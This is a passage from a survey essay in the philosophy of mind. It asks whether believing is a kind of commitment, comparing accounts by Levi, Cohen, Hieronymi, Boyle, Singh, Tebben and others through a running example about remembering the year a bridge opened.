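When k is 0, guessing is always worthwhile, even if Ruth has picked the year at random. People who score language models' answers also have to choose a k, whether or not they think of it that way. The lottery's threshold of 0.99 corresponds to a k of 99, which treats a mistake as 99 times as bad as a right answer is good. In these terms, Clifford wanted a very large k for every belief, while James thought that k was partly a matter of temperament.

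Ruth does not seem to commit herself to the date when she applies this rule. She only has to compare two numbers, such as 0.7 and 0.75, which a spreadsheet can do. If the quizmaster changes k from 1 to 3 between rounds, Ruth will answer in the first round and leave a blank in the second, though she has learned nothing about the bridge. If she answers only because k is 0, she is guessing.

A better comparison is with someone calculating whether to sign a lease. The calculation may give her a good reason to sign, but signing is a further step, and it matters because of the obligations it creates. The formula covers only the moment when Ruth answers. Whether she has committed herself to 1932 depends on whether she later keeps using the date, gives her grounds when asked, and takes it back if the archivist corrects her.

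### Assent, opinion, full belief and acceptance

The formula does suggest how a doubtful thinker might come to take a stand, and in 1971 Ronald de Sousa built a theory of assent along these lines. As Olsen (2014) explains in *Would You Believe That?*, de Sousa thought people have two kinds of belief. One kind consists of dispositions that come in degrees, which he modelled with probabilities, as Ramsey had. The other comes from assent, an act in which a person weighs these dispositions and draws an all-or-nothing conclusion.

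De Sousa called assent a bet on truth alone, in which the only stakes are being right and being wrong, so prizes and quiz rules don't count. That removes part of the difficulty about the quizmaster, because the relevant k is Ruth's own and depends on how much she minds error compared with how much she wants the answer. She decides whether to assent, but not how confident she is. Olsen complains that the boundary between the two kinds of belief is unclear, and Ruth's case supports the complaint. If she assented to 1932 when she first read about the bridge, her half memory might be what remains of that assent, or only a degree of confidence.

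Daniel Dennett adopted de Sousa's distinction in *Brainstorms* (1978) and called the results of assent "opinions". Keith Frankish, in The Splintered Mind's *If you want my opinion* (2007), describes such an opinion as a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. People often form one because somebody wants an answer, so they cut their deliberation short, put a half-formed thought into words and choose a side. According to Dennett, this is what it means to make up one's mind. He doubted that this step follows a formula, and in a passage that Olsen quotes, he says that people look at the pros and cons "and leap".

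Dennett also noticed that language can push people into saying something more exact than what they have in mind. His example is a spoken request that specifies more than the speaker had reason to want. Olsen extends the point to belief with the case of someone who tells the time by the sun. She has only a rough sense of how late it is, but to tell anyone else she has to name an hour and perhaps the minutes. Ruth may likewise have only a mental picture of a ribbon and some old cars, which would fit several years. If so, her friend's question helped to create the answer "1932", which wasn't already in her mind.

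For Dennett, opinions show up only in what people say, while beliefs and desires directly explain what they do. On this view, Ruth's answer expresses an opinion, and her refusal to order the bronze plaque reveals her belief. Frankish thinks this separates opinion from belief too sharply. He argues that opinions can guide conscious reasoning and decisions because people have further attitudes, usually unconscious, towards them. He is surely right about some cases, since a person who has made up her mind that a bank is unsafe may well move her money. But he is wary of opinions, which he calls "a necessary evil" in a comment under the post, because forming one ends deliberation and people often cling to theirs for too long.

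In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Isaac Levi treated reaching a belief as an active decision, in which a person weighs the value of new information against the risk of error. In the simplest case, she lists the possible answers to her question and chooses a number q between 0 and 1 to express how bold she is willing to be. She divides q by the number of answers and rules out every answer whose probability is below the result.

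Suppose Ruth's credences are 0.7 for 1932, 0.2 for 1930 and 0.1 for 1931. If she is as bold as possible, with q = 1, the cut-off is 1/3 and she rules out 1930 and 1931. With q = 0.4, the cut-off is about 0.13, so she rules out only 1931 and concludes that the bridge opened in 1930 or 1932. With q = 0.2, she rules out nothing.

The same rule deals with the lottery. If Ruth asks which of 1,000 tickets will win, each has a probability of 0.001, and the cut-off can't be higher than 0.001. No ticket's probability is below that, so she suspends judgement about all of them. But if she asks only whether ticket 1 will win, there are two possible answers, and a cut-off of 0.5 rules out a win. Her belief about ticket 1 therefore depends on which question she asks, and that is hard to accept.

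In later work, beginning with *The Enterprise of Knowledge* (1980), Levi described the full belief a person has once she reaches a conclusion. She gives the conclusion a credence of 1 and sees no serious possibility that it is false. She can still change her mind later if she finds good reason to, which Levi distinguished from doubting the conclusion now. He also said that full belief commits a person to everything that follows logically from it, including consequences she will never think of. She acquires some beliefs by routine, through the senses or from a trusted informant, and decides only on those she adds deliberately.

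So Levi ties belief to commitment but not to uncertainty. Ruth risks error while she decides whether to settle on 1932, but once she fully believes it, there is no such risk from her own point of view. Commitment and recognised uncertainty therefore overlap only while she is deciding.

In *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992), L. Jonathan Cohen defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it. He defined acceptance as a policy of using something as a premise when deciding what to do or think, whether or not it feels true. People can choose what to accept because they can choose their policies, but they can't choose what feels true to them. A person who accepts some premises is also bound to accept what she sees follows from them, whereas she may believe each premise and find that the conclusion still doesn't feel true.

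A lawyer who thinks her client is guilty can still adopt the premise that he is innocent and argue from it. Singh uses this example to show that adopting a premise is different from believing it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bas van Fraassen similarly held that a scientist can accept a theory as an adequate basis for research without thinking it literally true.

Cohen's policy is like a commitment because the lawyer has to stick to her premise and argue consistently from it. But she isn't answerable for its truth. If the client turns out to be guilty, she hasn't made a mistake, since she never held that he was innocent.

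In a 1992 paper, Michael Bratman tied acceptance more closely to particular occasions. Someone planning a building project may take for granted that the cost will be at the top of the builder's estimate, because running out of money halfway would be a disaster. If a friend then offers a bet on the final cost, she will name a lower figure. Her belief about the cost, which depends on her evidence, is the same in both cases. What she takes for granted depends on the stakes and on what she needs to agree on with other people. She has some choice about what she takes for granted, but little about what she believes.

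A dog that hears a key in the lock and runs to the door seems to believe that someone is coming home. De Sousa and Dennett can accept this description, because on their accounts an animal without language has beliefs even though it lacks assent and opinions. Cohen likewise thought that animals and infants believe things without accepting them. On Bratman's account, acceptance requires the ability to keep track of what one is taking for granted in one plan and not in another. Levi's full belief requires more than the dog's kind of belief, since it brings obligations that a dog couldn't recognise. Anyone who says that all believing is committing has to explain what the dog is doing. Cohen's definitions also allow the reverse case, in which a being accepts a great deal but believes nothing, because it can reason from premises but never feels that anything is true.

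## Accounts of belief as commitment since 2005

If believing is something people do, it is odd that they can't do it at will. Suppose someone offers Ruth a thousand dollars to believe the bridge opened in 1850. She can say that it did, or print it in her quiz, but she will still think it opened in 1932. In "Deciding to Believe" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that this inability is more than a quirk of human psychology. *Descartes and the Voluntariness of Belief* (2002) quotes his description of beliefs as "things which we, as it were, find we have".

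Williams thought that no creature could believe at will, because beliefs aim at truth. He contrasted believing with blushing, which people can't do at will, though it is easy to imagine creatures who can. *Doxastic Voluntarism, Pt. 1* (2011), a Harvard seminar handout, separates two arguments in his work. Suppose Ruth is offered money to believe that a bridge opened in 1850. The first argument concerns the moment before she acquires the belief. She would have to set out to believe this whether or not it was true, so she could hardly think of the result as a belief, which purports to represent how things are. The second argument concerns the moment after. If Ruth remembered that she had believed it for the money, she could no longer take it to be true. So she could never say of any belief she held that she had acquired it at will, and Williams doubted that anyone could have this ability without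 being able to know that they had used it.

The second argument has a gap. Hieronymi (2004), in *Controlling Attitudes*, retells Jonathan Bennett's story of an imaginary community called Credam. Its members occasionally will themselves to believe something for which they already have some evidence, and they immediately forget having done so. They know that they sometimes do this, although none of them can point to a present belief and say that it came about that way. The handout makes a similar point about forgetting. People know that they forget things, but nobody can name something that she has forgotten and still forgets. (It adds that Williams could reply that forgetting isn't an action.)

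Other philosophers have looked for special cases in which people might believe at will. According to *Evidence, Judgment, and Belief at Will*, none of the usual objections rules this out when the evidence on both sides is equally good. Rik Peels has appealed to beliefs that make themselves true. For example, a diver might be in a position where she will manage a dive if she believes she will, and fail if she doesn't. She could pick either belief knowing that it would turn out true. *“Believing at will is possible”−or is it?* argues that such cases don't refute Williams. Neither kind of case applies to Ruth, because her evidence favours 1932 and nothing she believes can change the date.

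Doxastic voluntarism is the thesis that people have voluntary control over their beliefs (Boespflug and Jackson, *Doxastic Voluntarism*, 2024). William Alston argued in 1988 that it makes sense to say people ought or ought not to believe things only if belief is voluntary, and that it makes no sense to say so because belief is involuntary. If he is right, Clifford could not properly blame the shipowner for his belief, though he could still blame him for sending out the ship. Philosophers who describe belief as a commitment have mostly wanted to keep criticisms like Clifford's while granting that Ruth can't believe something at will to earn the thousand dollars.

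### Settling a question

Hieronymi agrees with Williams that believing at will is impossible but gives a different argument. In her view, to believe that the butler is guilty is to settle for oneself the question of whether he is. Someone who has settled it is answerable to relevant questions and criticisms, such as what shows that he did it and how that fits with their other beliefs. Hieronymi calls attitudes of this kind "commitment-constituted".

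Suppose that your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, and that you are a terrible liar. You have an excellent reason to want to believe in his innocence. But like Ruth's thousand dollars, this reason bears only on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether he did it. If you find it convincing, you come to believe that it would be good to believe him innocent, but you are no closer to believing that he is.

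People can still manage their beliefs from the outside. In another of Hieronymi's examples, you can't sleep because you are worrying about whether your friends got home through a storm, so you phone them. Wanting to sleep is your reason for phoning, but your reason for believing that they are home is that they pick up. Hieronymi calls this managerial control, and contrasts it with the evaluative control that people exercise by making up their minds about what is true. Speed makes no difference. Cooking dinner is voluntary even though it takes many steps, and taking a pill that instantly produced a belief would still be a way of working on oneself. So the people of Credam manage their beliefs very quickly, but they don't believe at will either.

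Hieronymi argues that intentions resist being formed at will in the same way as beliefs do. A government may see that intending to retaliate would deter an attack, but see no reason to retaliate if the attack came. It can't form the intention just because having it would be useful. Yet most people regard intentions as clear cases of agency. So Williams's result that we can't believe at will doesn't show that believers are passive, unless it also shows that people are passive when they form intentions.

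Hieronymi's account, however, leaves no room for a separate act of assent. Ruth might decide to raise her arm and fail because it has gone numb, but if she settles the question of when the bridge opened by concluding that it was 1932, she already believes it. Hieronymi also distinguishes having enough reason to believe something from finding the reason convincing. Two people could share Ruth's half memory and both be reasonable, even if only one is convinced. If Ruth thinks 1932 is merely the most likely year, she hasn't settled the question in Hieronymi's sense, whatever she tells her friend.

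In *‘Making up Your Mind’ and the Activity of Reason*, Matthew Boyle argues against what he calls the Process Theory, which holds that a person is active only when she deliberates and reaches a judgment, and that the belief is what the judgment leaves behind. Boyle thinks this would make people responsible for their beliefs in the way they are responsible for a bicycle they once acquired and now have to look after. *Active Belief* (Boyle 2011) proposes instead that people exercise control in holding their beliefs, which are "themselves our acts".

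Treating belief as an act raises a difficulty, because acts happen at a time, whereas beliefs last for years. Koziolek, in *Belief as an Act of Reason*, explains an answer using a distinction that Boyle takes from Aristotle. Walking to the shop is a process, which is incomplete until the walker arrives, so someone who was walking to the shop may never have walked to it. Strolling is an activity in the narrower sense, because anyone who was strolling has already strolled. Boyle classes believing with strolling, as an activity "in stasis", which needn't involve any bustle.

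Koziolek finds that some activities do fit this description. A person holding a glass of whisky is doing something, even if she is standing completely still with nothing on her mind. But while it is normal to say that someone was holding a glass while the eggs fried, it is very strange to say "While I was believing that today was Friday, I fried an egg". Koziolek concludes that belief is a state, though it may be a state in which a person's ability to reason is at work, and not just the result of an earlier use of that ability. Koziolek thus concedes much of what Boyle wanted, but gives up the claim that people are directly responsible for their beliefs because believing is an exercise of agency, and is inclined to accept that they are responsible only indirectly.

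English grammar isn't decisive evidence about the mind, but Boyle still has to explain what Ruth is doing between Monday and Thursday, when she never thinks about the bridge. Holding a belief is easier to recognise as an activity when the believer is tempted to give it up. Paul (2015), in *The courage of conviction*, argues that people have a partly volitional power to keep a belief when tempted to abandon it. Ruth's friend might raise an eyebrow at her answer of 1932, which gives her no information about bridges but makes her want to back down. If she reminds herself that the raised eyebrow isn't evidence and keeps her answer, she seems to be doing something, though most beliefs never come under that kind of pressure.

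### Singh's account of commitment

In an essay in *The Nature of Belief* (2026), Singh argues that Hieronymi describes a consequence of believing but leaves out what produces it. On this view, Hieronymi's account doesn't explain what Ruth does that makes her answerable for the date.

On Singh's account, when Ruth believes that the bridge opened in 1932, she represents it as having opened then, as she would if she were imagining its opening day. But she also exercises a normative power, which is the ability to change what standards or obligations apply to someone by an act of will. For example, when she promises to feed a neighbour's cat on Saturday, she makes it wrong for herself to spend Saturday at the beach, which was fine a minute earlier. When she believes that the bridge opened in 1932, she subjects her representation to the standard that it is correct if and only if the bridge opened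 in 1932. If it opened in 1930, she has fallen short of a standard that she imposed on herself. Singh doesn't suppose that she thinks about standards or directly wills to be answerable to her friend. Her answerability follows from the standard, much as a duty to buy cat food may follow from the promise.

The words "only if" make the commitment exclusive. Singh calls belief monogamous because, like a monogamous marriage and unlike a friendship, it rules out making the same commitment to anything else. If Ruth could also make her representation correct on condition that it was comforting or saved her a trip to the archive, it would no longer be a belief.

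Cohen had already defined acceptance as a commitment to a policy, so the account needs more than the idea of commitment to separate belief from acceptance. Singh distinguishes two kinds of norm. Output-side norms concern what a person should do once she is treating something as true, such as reasoning from it and acting on it. Belief and acceptance may share these norms, with acceptance limited to a context. Input-side norms concern when it is correct to represent something as true. The input-side norm is truth for belief and some practical condition for acceptance. Ruth's use of 1932 in the pub quiz succeeds if the sheets get printed and the evening goes smoothly, even if the bridge opened in 1930.

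Similarly, assumptions, unlike beliefs, are not subject to a standard of truth. To prove that the square root of 2 is not a fraction, a mathematician assumes that it is a fraction a/b in its lowest terms. Then a² = 2b², so a is even and equals 2c for some whole number c. Substituting gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is also even, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in its lowest terms. The mathematician made the false assumption in order to reach this contradiction. If assuming were subject to a standard of truth, every proof of this kind would contain a mistake. Singh thinks that idle imagining may be subject to no standard at all.

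Singh explains belief's tie to evidence in two parts. First, people should believe on good evidence because they have no direct access to the truth about most things, so they can try to meet the standard of truth only by following the evidence. Second, someone who commits to the truth of a proposition takes on the duty to heed evidence, even if she never thought about evidence when she did so. In the same way, someone who commits herself to another person can't then say that she never agreed to do the particular things the commitment requires.

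People also can't help responding to evidence, at least roughly. Singh says this is because a person who wills her representation to be bound by truth can't knowingly ignore what she takes to bear on the truth. Such a person may fall short of her commitment through wishful thinking, but she can't hold a belief for reasons she regards as irrelevant.

The comparison with promises runs into a problem here. Ruth can promise to feed the cat, then knowingly break her promise by going to the beach, and the promise still binds her. If commitment to truth worked like that, she should be able to believe in 1850 for the money while knowing that she was breaking her commitment. Singh answers that she wouldn't then be sincerely committed to the truth, so her attitude wouldn't be a belief. That may be right, but nothing about commitments in general explains it, so the explanation has to come from what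 is special about commitment to truth.

### Norms that believers impose on themselves

Many philosophers who don't mention commitment agree that a belief is correct if and only if it is true, and hold that being subject to this norm is part of what belief is. This position is usually called normativism. Ralph Wedgwood holds that nothing more basic explains the norm. Nishi Shah and David Velleman say that it belongs to the concept of belief, so anyone who asks herself what to believe has to apply it. Singh objects that this explains only how people think about belief. Someone who ignored the norm would show a poor grasp of the concept, but her attitude could still be a belief.

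Velleman had earlier taken the phrase "beliefs aim at truth" more literally, as a claim about what regulates a person's beliefs. Shah raised a dilemma for this view. If truth regulates beliefs only loosely, other considerations can influence them, and it is unclear why people deliberating about what to believe look only at evidence. If truth regulates beliefs strictly, wishful thinking is impossible, but it plainly happens. Singh replies that a representation can be subject to only one standard and still not always meet it.

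Schnurr (2017), in *The Unruly Mind*, rejects every version of normativism. Rules make something a serve in tennis, and promises also depend on rules, but these are social practices. Schnurr prefers to compare belief to boiling, a state that a liquid is in because of plain facts about it. Schnurr also wants the norms of belief to be strict enough that nobody can opt out, and doubts that the nature of the mind can supply such norms, because "the mind is too unruly to be its own lawbook".

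This is a serious worry for a view on which believers set their own standards. Someone Ruth has made a promise to can release her from it, so perhaps Ruth can release herself from a standard she set. Singh can answer that giving up the standard means giving up the belief, so Ruth is bound by the standard for as long as she holds the belief. This answer works for Ruth, but Clifford's shipowner is a harder case. If he deceives himself about the ship, he believes it is safe and has fallen short of his commitment. But if he noticed that he was calling it safe only to avoid the cost of repairs, then on Singh's account he wouldn't believe it was safe, and Clifford would have no belief to condemn.

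Singh accepts Williams's point that nobody can acquire a belief regardless of its truth, but denies that this makes belief involuntary. Similarly, nobody can sincerely assert that the bridge opened in 1850 while thinking that it opened in 1932, yet sincere assertion is still a voluntary act, one that a person can perform only in a certain way. Singh says that belief involves "a will to truth" rather than a will to believe. This also blocks Alston's argument, because belief is voluntary in the sense that criticism requires, even though it is involuntary in another sense.

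The drawback is a weak notion of voluntariness. Ruth's belief counts as voluntary because it involves her will, which doesn't mean she could have refrained from it. She can at least refrain from asserting the date. Descartes thought a person could withhold assent when her ideas were unclear, but Singh doesn't say whether Ruth can do so at a credence of 0.7.

Singh leaves doubt out of the definition and so avoids the absurd result about the archivist, who commits to 1932 exactly as Ruth does. But the same omission means the account does not capture the distinctive feature of Ruth's position, that she knowingly risks being wrong.

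### Raining, but I don't believe it

The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it sounds absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it". This is puzzling because the sentence could easily be true, since a person can fail to believe that it is raining when it is. Their friend can say "It is raining, but they don't believe it", and the next day they can say that it was raining and they didn't believe it. The absurdity appears only when they say it of themselves in the present tense. "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't" sounds just as absurd.

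On one type of solution, people who believe something also believe that they believe it. A speaker who says "It is raining and I don't believe it" shows, by asserting that it is raining, that she believes it, and so presumably that she believes that she believes it. But she also says that she doesn't believe it. On this solution the conflict concerns her own mind, since what she says about the weather is consistent. Singh thinks that this understates how absurd the sentence is. It seems as absurd as "It is raining and it isn't", and the speaker seems to have conflicting views about the rain itself.

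Singh's solution depends on what people express when they say "I believe". If believing is being committed to a proposition's truth, then "I believe that it is raining" expresses that commitment, even though its grammar suggests a report about the speaker. "It is raining" expresses the same commitment. So a person who says "It is raining, but I don't believe it" expresses a commitment about the rain and the lack of one, and a person who says "It is raining, but I believe that it isn't" expresses two opposed commitments. In both cases the conflict is about the weather. (Marcus reaches a similar result without using the notion of commitment.)

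This fits ordinary conversation fairly well. When Ruth says "1932, I believe", her friend will take her to be talking about the bridge, and if he replies "No, 1930", he is disagreeing about the bridge, not denying that she has the belief. But people do sometimes report on their own minds as an observer would. After months of therapy, a man might say, "My brother has forgiven me, but apparently I still don't believe it." He means it, and it isn't absurd. Singh could say that the man is using "believe" for something other than his commitments, such as an old fear that they haven't dislodged. That reply is plausible in this case, but it needs an independent way to tell when "believe" has changed its meaning.

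### Tebben's separation of belief from commitment

In *Belief isn't voluntary, but commitment is* (2018), Nicholas Tebben treats commitment as separate from belief rather than part of it. Tebben argues that the two usually go together and that philosophers have failed to distinguish them because of historical accident. On this account, a belief is a psychological state that evidence causes, while a commitment is a normative status, like being married or having sold a car, that people can take on or decline.

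Tebben (2017), in *Knowledge requires commitment (instead of belief)*, describes a commitment as restricting what a person may do without physically preventing her from doing it. For example, someone who has sold her car may no longer drive it. Similarly, a person who commits to the truth of a proposition may not act or reason as if it were false. She also needs the right standing to make the commitment properly. Committing to a proposition without evidence is possible but improper, like selling a stolen car. And just as wedding vows made at gunpoint don't bind anyone, a commitment has to be voluntary.

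If you look out of the window and see snow falling, you can't help believing that it is snowing. What you see also entitles you to commit yourself to that proposition, and normally you do. Tebben thinks this is why people confuse belief with commitment. But beliefs explain behaviour, while commitments are causally inert. When a chess player moves her king because it is in check, her belief that it is in check causes the move, and the rule against leaving a king in check makes sense of the move without causing it.

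Tebben argues that knowledge requires the commitment, and not the belief. The main argument starts from eliminative materialism, the theory that neuroscience will replace psychology and that there are no beliefs. Tebben treats this as a scientific hypothesis that research might confirm. Good research that arrives at the truth produces knowledge, so someone could come to know that there are no beliefs without believing it. A critic can reply that if there are no beliefs, there is no knowledge either, and that the researchers would have ended up with something else, perhaps a reliable set of instruments and textbooks.

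A more appealing argument concerns proofs. A watertight proof compels belief, and being compelled to do something doesn't seem like an achievement, but working through a proof and learning from it does. Tebben argues that the proof compels only the belief, and that it gives the reader a reason to commit herself to the conclusion, which is where she achieves something.

This division deals well with Williams and Alston. Ruth can't help how strongly her half memory inclines her to 1932, and nobody should blame her for it. But she can choose whether to stand behind the date, and her friend can criticise her if she does so without good grounds. Tebben's account of why grounds matter is less satisfying. Tebben says that asserting things without evidence is uncooperative and invites uncooperative behaviour in return, so a person who commits herself without evidence undermines her own interests.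 That explains why Ruth shouldn't mislead her friend, but it gives her much less reason to be careful about a date she will never mention. Singh's standard of truth applies in both cases.

Anyone who accepts Tebben's view must also give up the thesis that to believe is to commit oneself. Ruth still commits herself, but she could have had the belief without the commitment.

### Commitments a person hasn't noticed

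Singh and Tebben mostly discuss commitment to a single proposition, but a person's beliefs also seem to commit her to what follows from them, as Levi held. J. R. G. Williams's *Commitment issues in the naive theory of belief* begins with two friends, Ada and Beth, arguing about a murder. Beth insists that the butler is innocent. She also believes that the murderer was a member of staff, that whoever was in the shed at midnight did it, that the person in the shed was over six feet tall, and that the butler is the only member of staff over six feet. Ada points out that these four beliefs already commit Beth to the butler's guilt. Beth can accept that he is guilty, give up one of the four beliefs, or refuse to do either, which is irrational but possible.

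It isn't always clear what follows from what. Ada's next example is a proof that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. If √2 to the power of √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives another example, because the exponents multiply to 2 and √2 squared is 2. Beth accepts each step but denies that she is committed to the conclusion, because she follows intuitionistic logic, in which one can't assume without proof that a number is either rational or not. Ada says that Beth's commitments depend on which logic is correct, whether or not Beth accepts it. Williams calls Ada's conception of commitment externalist and Beth's internalist, and thinks that the internalist one matters for whether a person is rational.

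Both conceptions imply that almost everyone is committed to every claim, because almost everyone has some hidden inconsistency in their beliefs. Suppose Ada believes the axioms of arithmetic but also believes, because someone she trusts told her, that Fermat's Last Theorem is false. (The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2.) The axioms imply the theorem, so she is committed to it. She is therefore also committed to the claim that either the theorem is true or the moon is made of green cheese, since the theorem's truth is enough to make that claim true. But she believes the theorem is false, so she is committed to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. The same steps would commit her to any other claim.

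In Makinson's preface paradox, an author asserts every claim in her book but admits in the preface that some of them are wrong. Her claims are jointly inconsistent, and in classical logic inconsistent claims entail everything. If she is committed to whatever her claims entail, she is committed to the moon being made of green cheese, and it doesn't seem that a reader could hold her to that.

Williams looks for help in Robert Stalnaker's theory of belief, which faces a cruder version of the problem. Stalnaker allows that a person may be in several belief states, each consistent but in conflict with the others. If commitments followed from only one such state at a time, Ada's arithmetic and her bad information about Fermat would not combine to commit her to the claim about cheese. But Beth could then avoid commitment to the butler's guilt by keeping her four beliefs in separate states, when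 Ada's criticism was that she should put them together.

The puzzle matters for Singh because people have beliefs that they never formed by a separate act, such as the belief that there are fewer than nine planets. Singh suggests that a person has an implicit commitment in such cases, one that she would easily derive from her explicit commitments if she were living up to them. Under this restriction, Ada isn't implicitly committed to Fermat's Last Theorem, because its proof is very long. But the preface writer is still implicitly committed to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, because her beliefs are obviously inconsistent and the claim is easy to derive from them.

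### Dogs, mugs and implicit bias

These accounts treat the dog that hears a key in the lock differently. Boyle makes claims only about the beliefs of rational creatures and mature human beings. Hieronymi says that a belief leaves anyone who has it open to criticism, and that in creatures who reflect and use language this takes the form of being answerable. Singh says that the account applies most plausibly to beliefs that a person has at some point asserted, aloud or in her head, and that how far it extends to other beliefs is a difficult question. Tebben's account accommodates the dog most easily, because it allows the dog to have beliefs without commitments.

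Bernard Williams thought that animals have beliefs only in an impoverished sense, because they can't assert them. He also imagined a machine that makes assertions, some based on evidence, but has no will and so can't choose to assert anything insincerely. He thought that people would credit it with something like knowledge but not with anything like belief. By that test, whether a language model can believe would depend mainly on whether it can lie.

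Infants make it harder to divide minds into those that commit and those that don't. A baby who sees someone hide a toy under a cushion will look for it there. At five she will do the same, and if asked why, she will say "because I saw you put it there". It seems natural to say that she believed the toy was under the cushion both times and has since learned to defend her beliefs. A defender of commitment could say that the older child's belief is a new kind of state that guides her actions in the same way, but that view needs more evidence than her new ability to answer questions.

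Adults also acquire many beliefs without deciding to. Someone who glances at her desk and sees a coffee mug immediately believes it is there. Singh can say that the visual experience itself involves no commitment, which helps explain why people make no mistake when a straight stick half in water looks bent to them, even though they know it is straight. But the belief about the mug would be a mistake if there were no mug, so on Singh's account the person must have exercised a normative power in the course of a glance.

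Chrysippus would have seen no problem in this, since he thought that a person could assent without deliberating. But exercising a normative power usually requires more than this. People don't make promises by accident, and Tebben says that an accidental commitment binds nobody. If a person can exercise the power without noticing and without being able to do otherwise, it bears little resemblance to promising, and Grene's worry about finding commitments everywhere applies again. Singh could instead say that perceptual beliefs are implicit commitments too, but they aren't derived from explicit commitments, which more often rest on them.

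Implicit bias presents the opposite problem, a state that guides behaviour but conflicts with what a person avows. An examiner might sincerely say that men and women are equally good at physics, and defend the claim with data, but regularly give lower marks to the same answer when a woman's name is at the top. Does he believe that women are worse at physics? *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* describes the choice these cases force. Either some beliefs don't show up in what people say, or some states that guide action aren't beliefs. Intellectualists choose the second option, so they hold that the examiner believes what he says.

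Singh's account supports a similar conclusion. If the bias is a stubborn representation that conflicts with the examiner's commitments, it isn't a belief, and Singh says the same about delusions of that kind. This explains why the examiner would be horrified to see his marks and wouldn't defend them. It also means that his beliefs aren't the best guide to how he will mark the next paper, even though predicting behaviour is one of the main uses of the notion of belief.

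Delusions and biases are a problem for anyone who thinks that beliefs have to respond to evidence. McGrath (2025), in *Belief as emotion*, reports that Miriam Schleifer McCormick takes them as grounds for thinking that belief is an emotion, but doubts that they undermine the usual view so much. Grace Helton's response is milder. For a state to count as a belief, she requires only that the person be able to revise it rationally, even if they never do. By that standard the examiner's bias might be a belief, provided that enough evidence could lead him to revise it. He would then have two conflicting beliefs but have committed himself to only one of them.

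The last worry is that committing oneself to the truth of something already requires having beliefs. To commit herself to the truth of her representation of the bridge, Ruth would apparently have to think that she has such a representation and that her evidence is good enough to justify the commitment. Those thoughts look like beliefs. If they are commitments too, they require further beliefs in turn, and Ruth could never form a first belief.

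Hieronymi can stop this regress early because, on her account, finding the reasons convincing is already believing, so Ruth doesn't first need to believe that they are convincing. Singh can say that the representation and the commitment arise together, so there is no earlier belief for the commitment to act on. A person also doesn't need a theory of what she is doing. A child can promise to share a toy, and feel bound by the promise, before she can say what an obligation is.

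But Singh also requires Ruth to be guided by what she takes to be evidence. If taking her half memory as evidence is another belief, the regress starts again. If it is only a tendency to be moved by the memory, the dog has a similar tendency when it hears the key. The dog then does, without committing itself to anything, much of what Singh wanted the commitment to explain.

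## Believing while aware that one may be wrong

Singh leaves doubt out of the definition of belief, yet people often say "I believe" because they have doubts. Someone who hears a patter on the roof can say "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining" without sounding odd. If she says "It's raining, but I'm not sure it's raining", she sounds confused. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, use this contrast to argue against the common assumption that a person needs the same evidence to believe something as to assert it. If the assumption were true, anyone entitled to say the first sentence would also be entitled to say the second. They conclude that believing something only requires thinking it likely, whereas asserting it requires something closer to complete confidence.

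They also point to how "think" and "believe" are used with "not". "I don't think she's coming" normally means that the speaker thinks she isn't coming. Similarly, "I don't like him" suggests dislike, but "I don't love him" doesn't suggest hatred. In their view, only verbs for weak attitudes follow this pattern. Their most striking example is a race in which horses A, B and C have a 45%, 28% and 27% chance of winning. It seems fine to say "I believe horse A will win", although A is more likely to lose than to win.

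By this standard, Ruth believes that the bridge opened in 1932, although her credence is 0.7. The archivist, who has no doubts about the date, believes it too. For Hawthorne and colleagues, belief allows doubt but doesn't require it. They therefore avoid the absurd result that the archivist doesn't believe the date, but for the same reason their argument doesn't support the claim that believers recognise they may be wrong.

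### Belief as a best guess

In *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, Holguín (2022) argues that to think something is to guess that it is the answer to the question at hand. Holguín presents this as a theory of thinking, but sees strong reasons to identify thinking with believing, since it is hard to make sense of "I think it's raining, but I wouldn't say I believe it is".

Suppose one person holds 48 of the 100 tickets in a lottery and 52 other people hold one each. If someone asks Ruth who she thinks will win, she can reasonably name the person with 48 tickets. She could do the same if the favourite held 10 of 1,000 tickets, a chance of just 1%, and everyone else held one. So no credence is too low for a guess, provided that each alternative is less likely. A guess can also become unreasonable even as its chance rises, if an alternative becomes more likely. If a tipster gives horses A, B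 and C chances of 40%, 35% and 25%, Ruth may think that A will win. If she then learns that the chances are really 45%, 50% and 5%, she should stop thinking so, because B is more likely to win.

What she should think also depends on what someone asks her. Suppose that James Bond is in London with a probability of 40%, and in Berlin, Frankfurt or Munich with a probability of 20% each. The natural answer to "Which city is he in?" is London, but the natural answer to "Which country is he in?" is Germany, at 60%. Levi's treatment of the lottery had the same feature. This is a difficulty, because nobody would say both that Bond is in London and that he is in Germany. Holguín replies that people don't fully notice how the question affects the meaning of "think", and that any theory has to explain why each answer sounds fine on its own.

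Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, explain such patterns as a trade-off between being right and being informative. In their example, Latif is choosing between four law schools, and past applicants in his position went to Yale (38%), Harvard (30%), Stanford (20%) and NYU (12%). "Yale" is a good guess, and so is "Yale or Harvard". But "Yale, Stanford or NYU" is strange, even though it is slightly more likely to be right than "Yale or Harvard".

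A simple calculation shows how a trade-off could produce this. Suppose a wrong guess is worth 0, and a right guess is worth 1, multiplied by a number b for each school it rules out. The expected value of a guess is then its probability of being right times its value if right. A larger b means the guesser cares more about giving a specific answer.

| Guess | Probability | Expected value, b = 1.2 | Expected value, b = 1.5 | Expected value, b = 2 |
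|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale | 38% | 0.66 | 1.28 | 3.04 |
| Yale or Harvard | 68% | 0.98 | 1.53 | 2.72 |
| Yale, Harvard or Stanford | 88% | 1.06 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| One of the four | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yale, Stanford or NYU | 70% | 0.84 | 1.05 | 1.40 |

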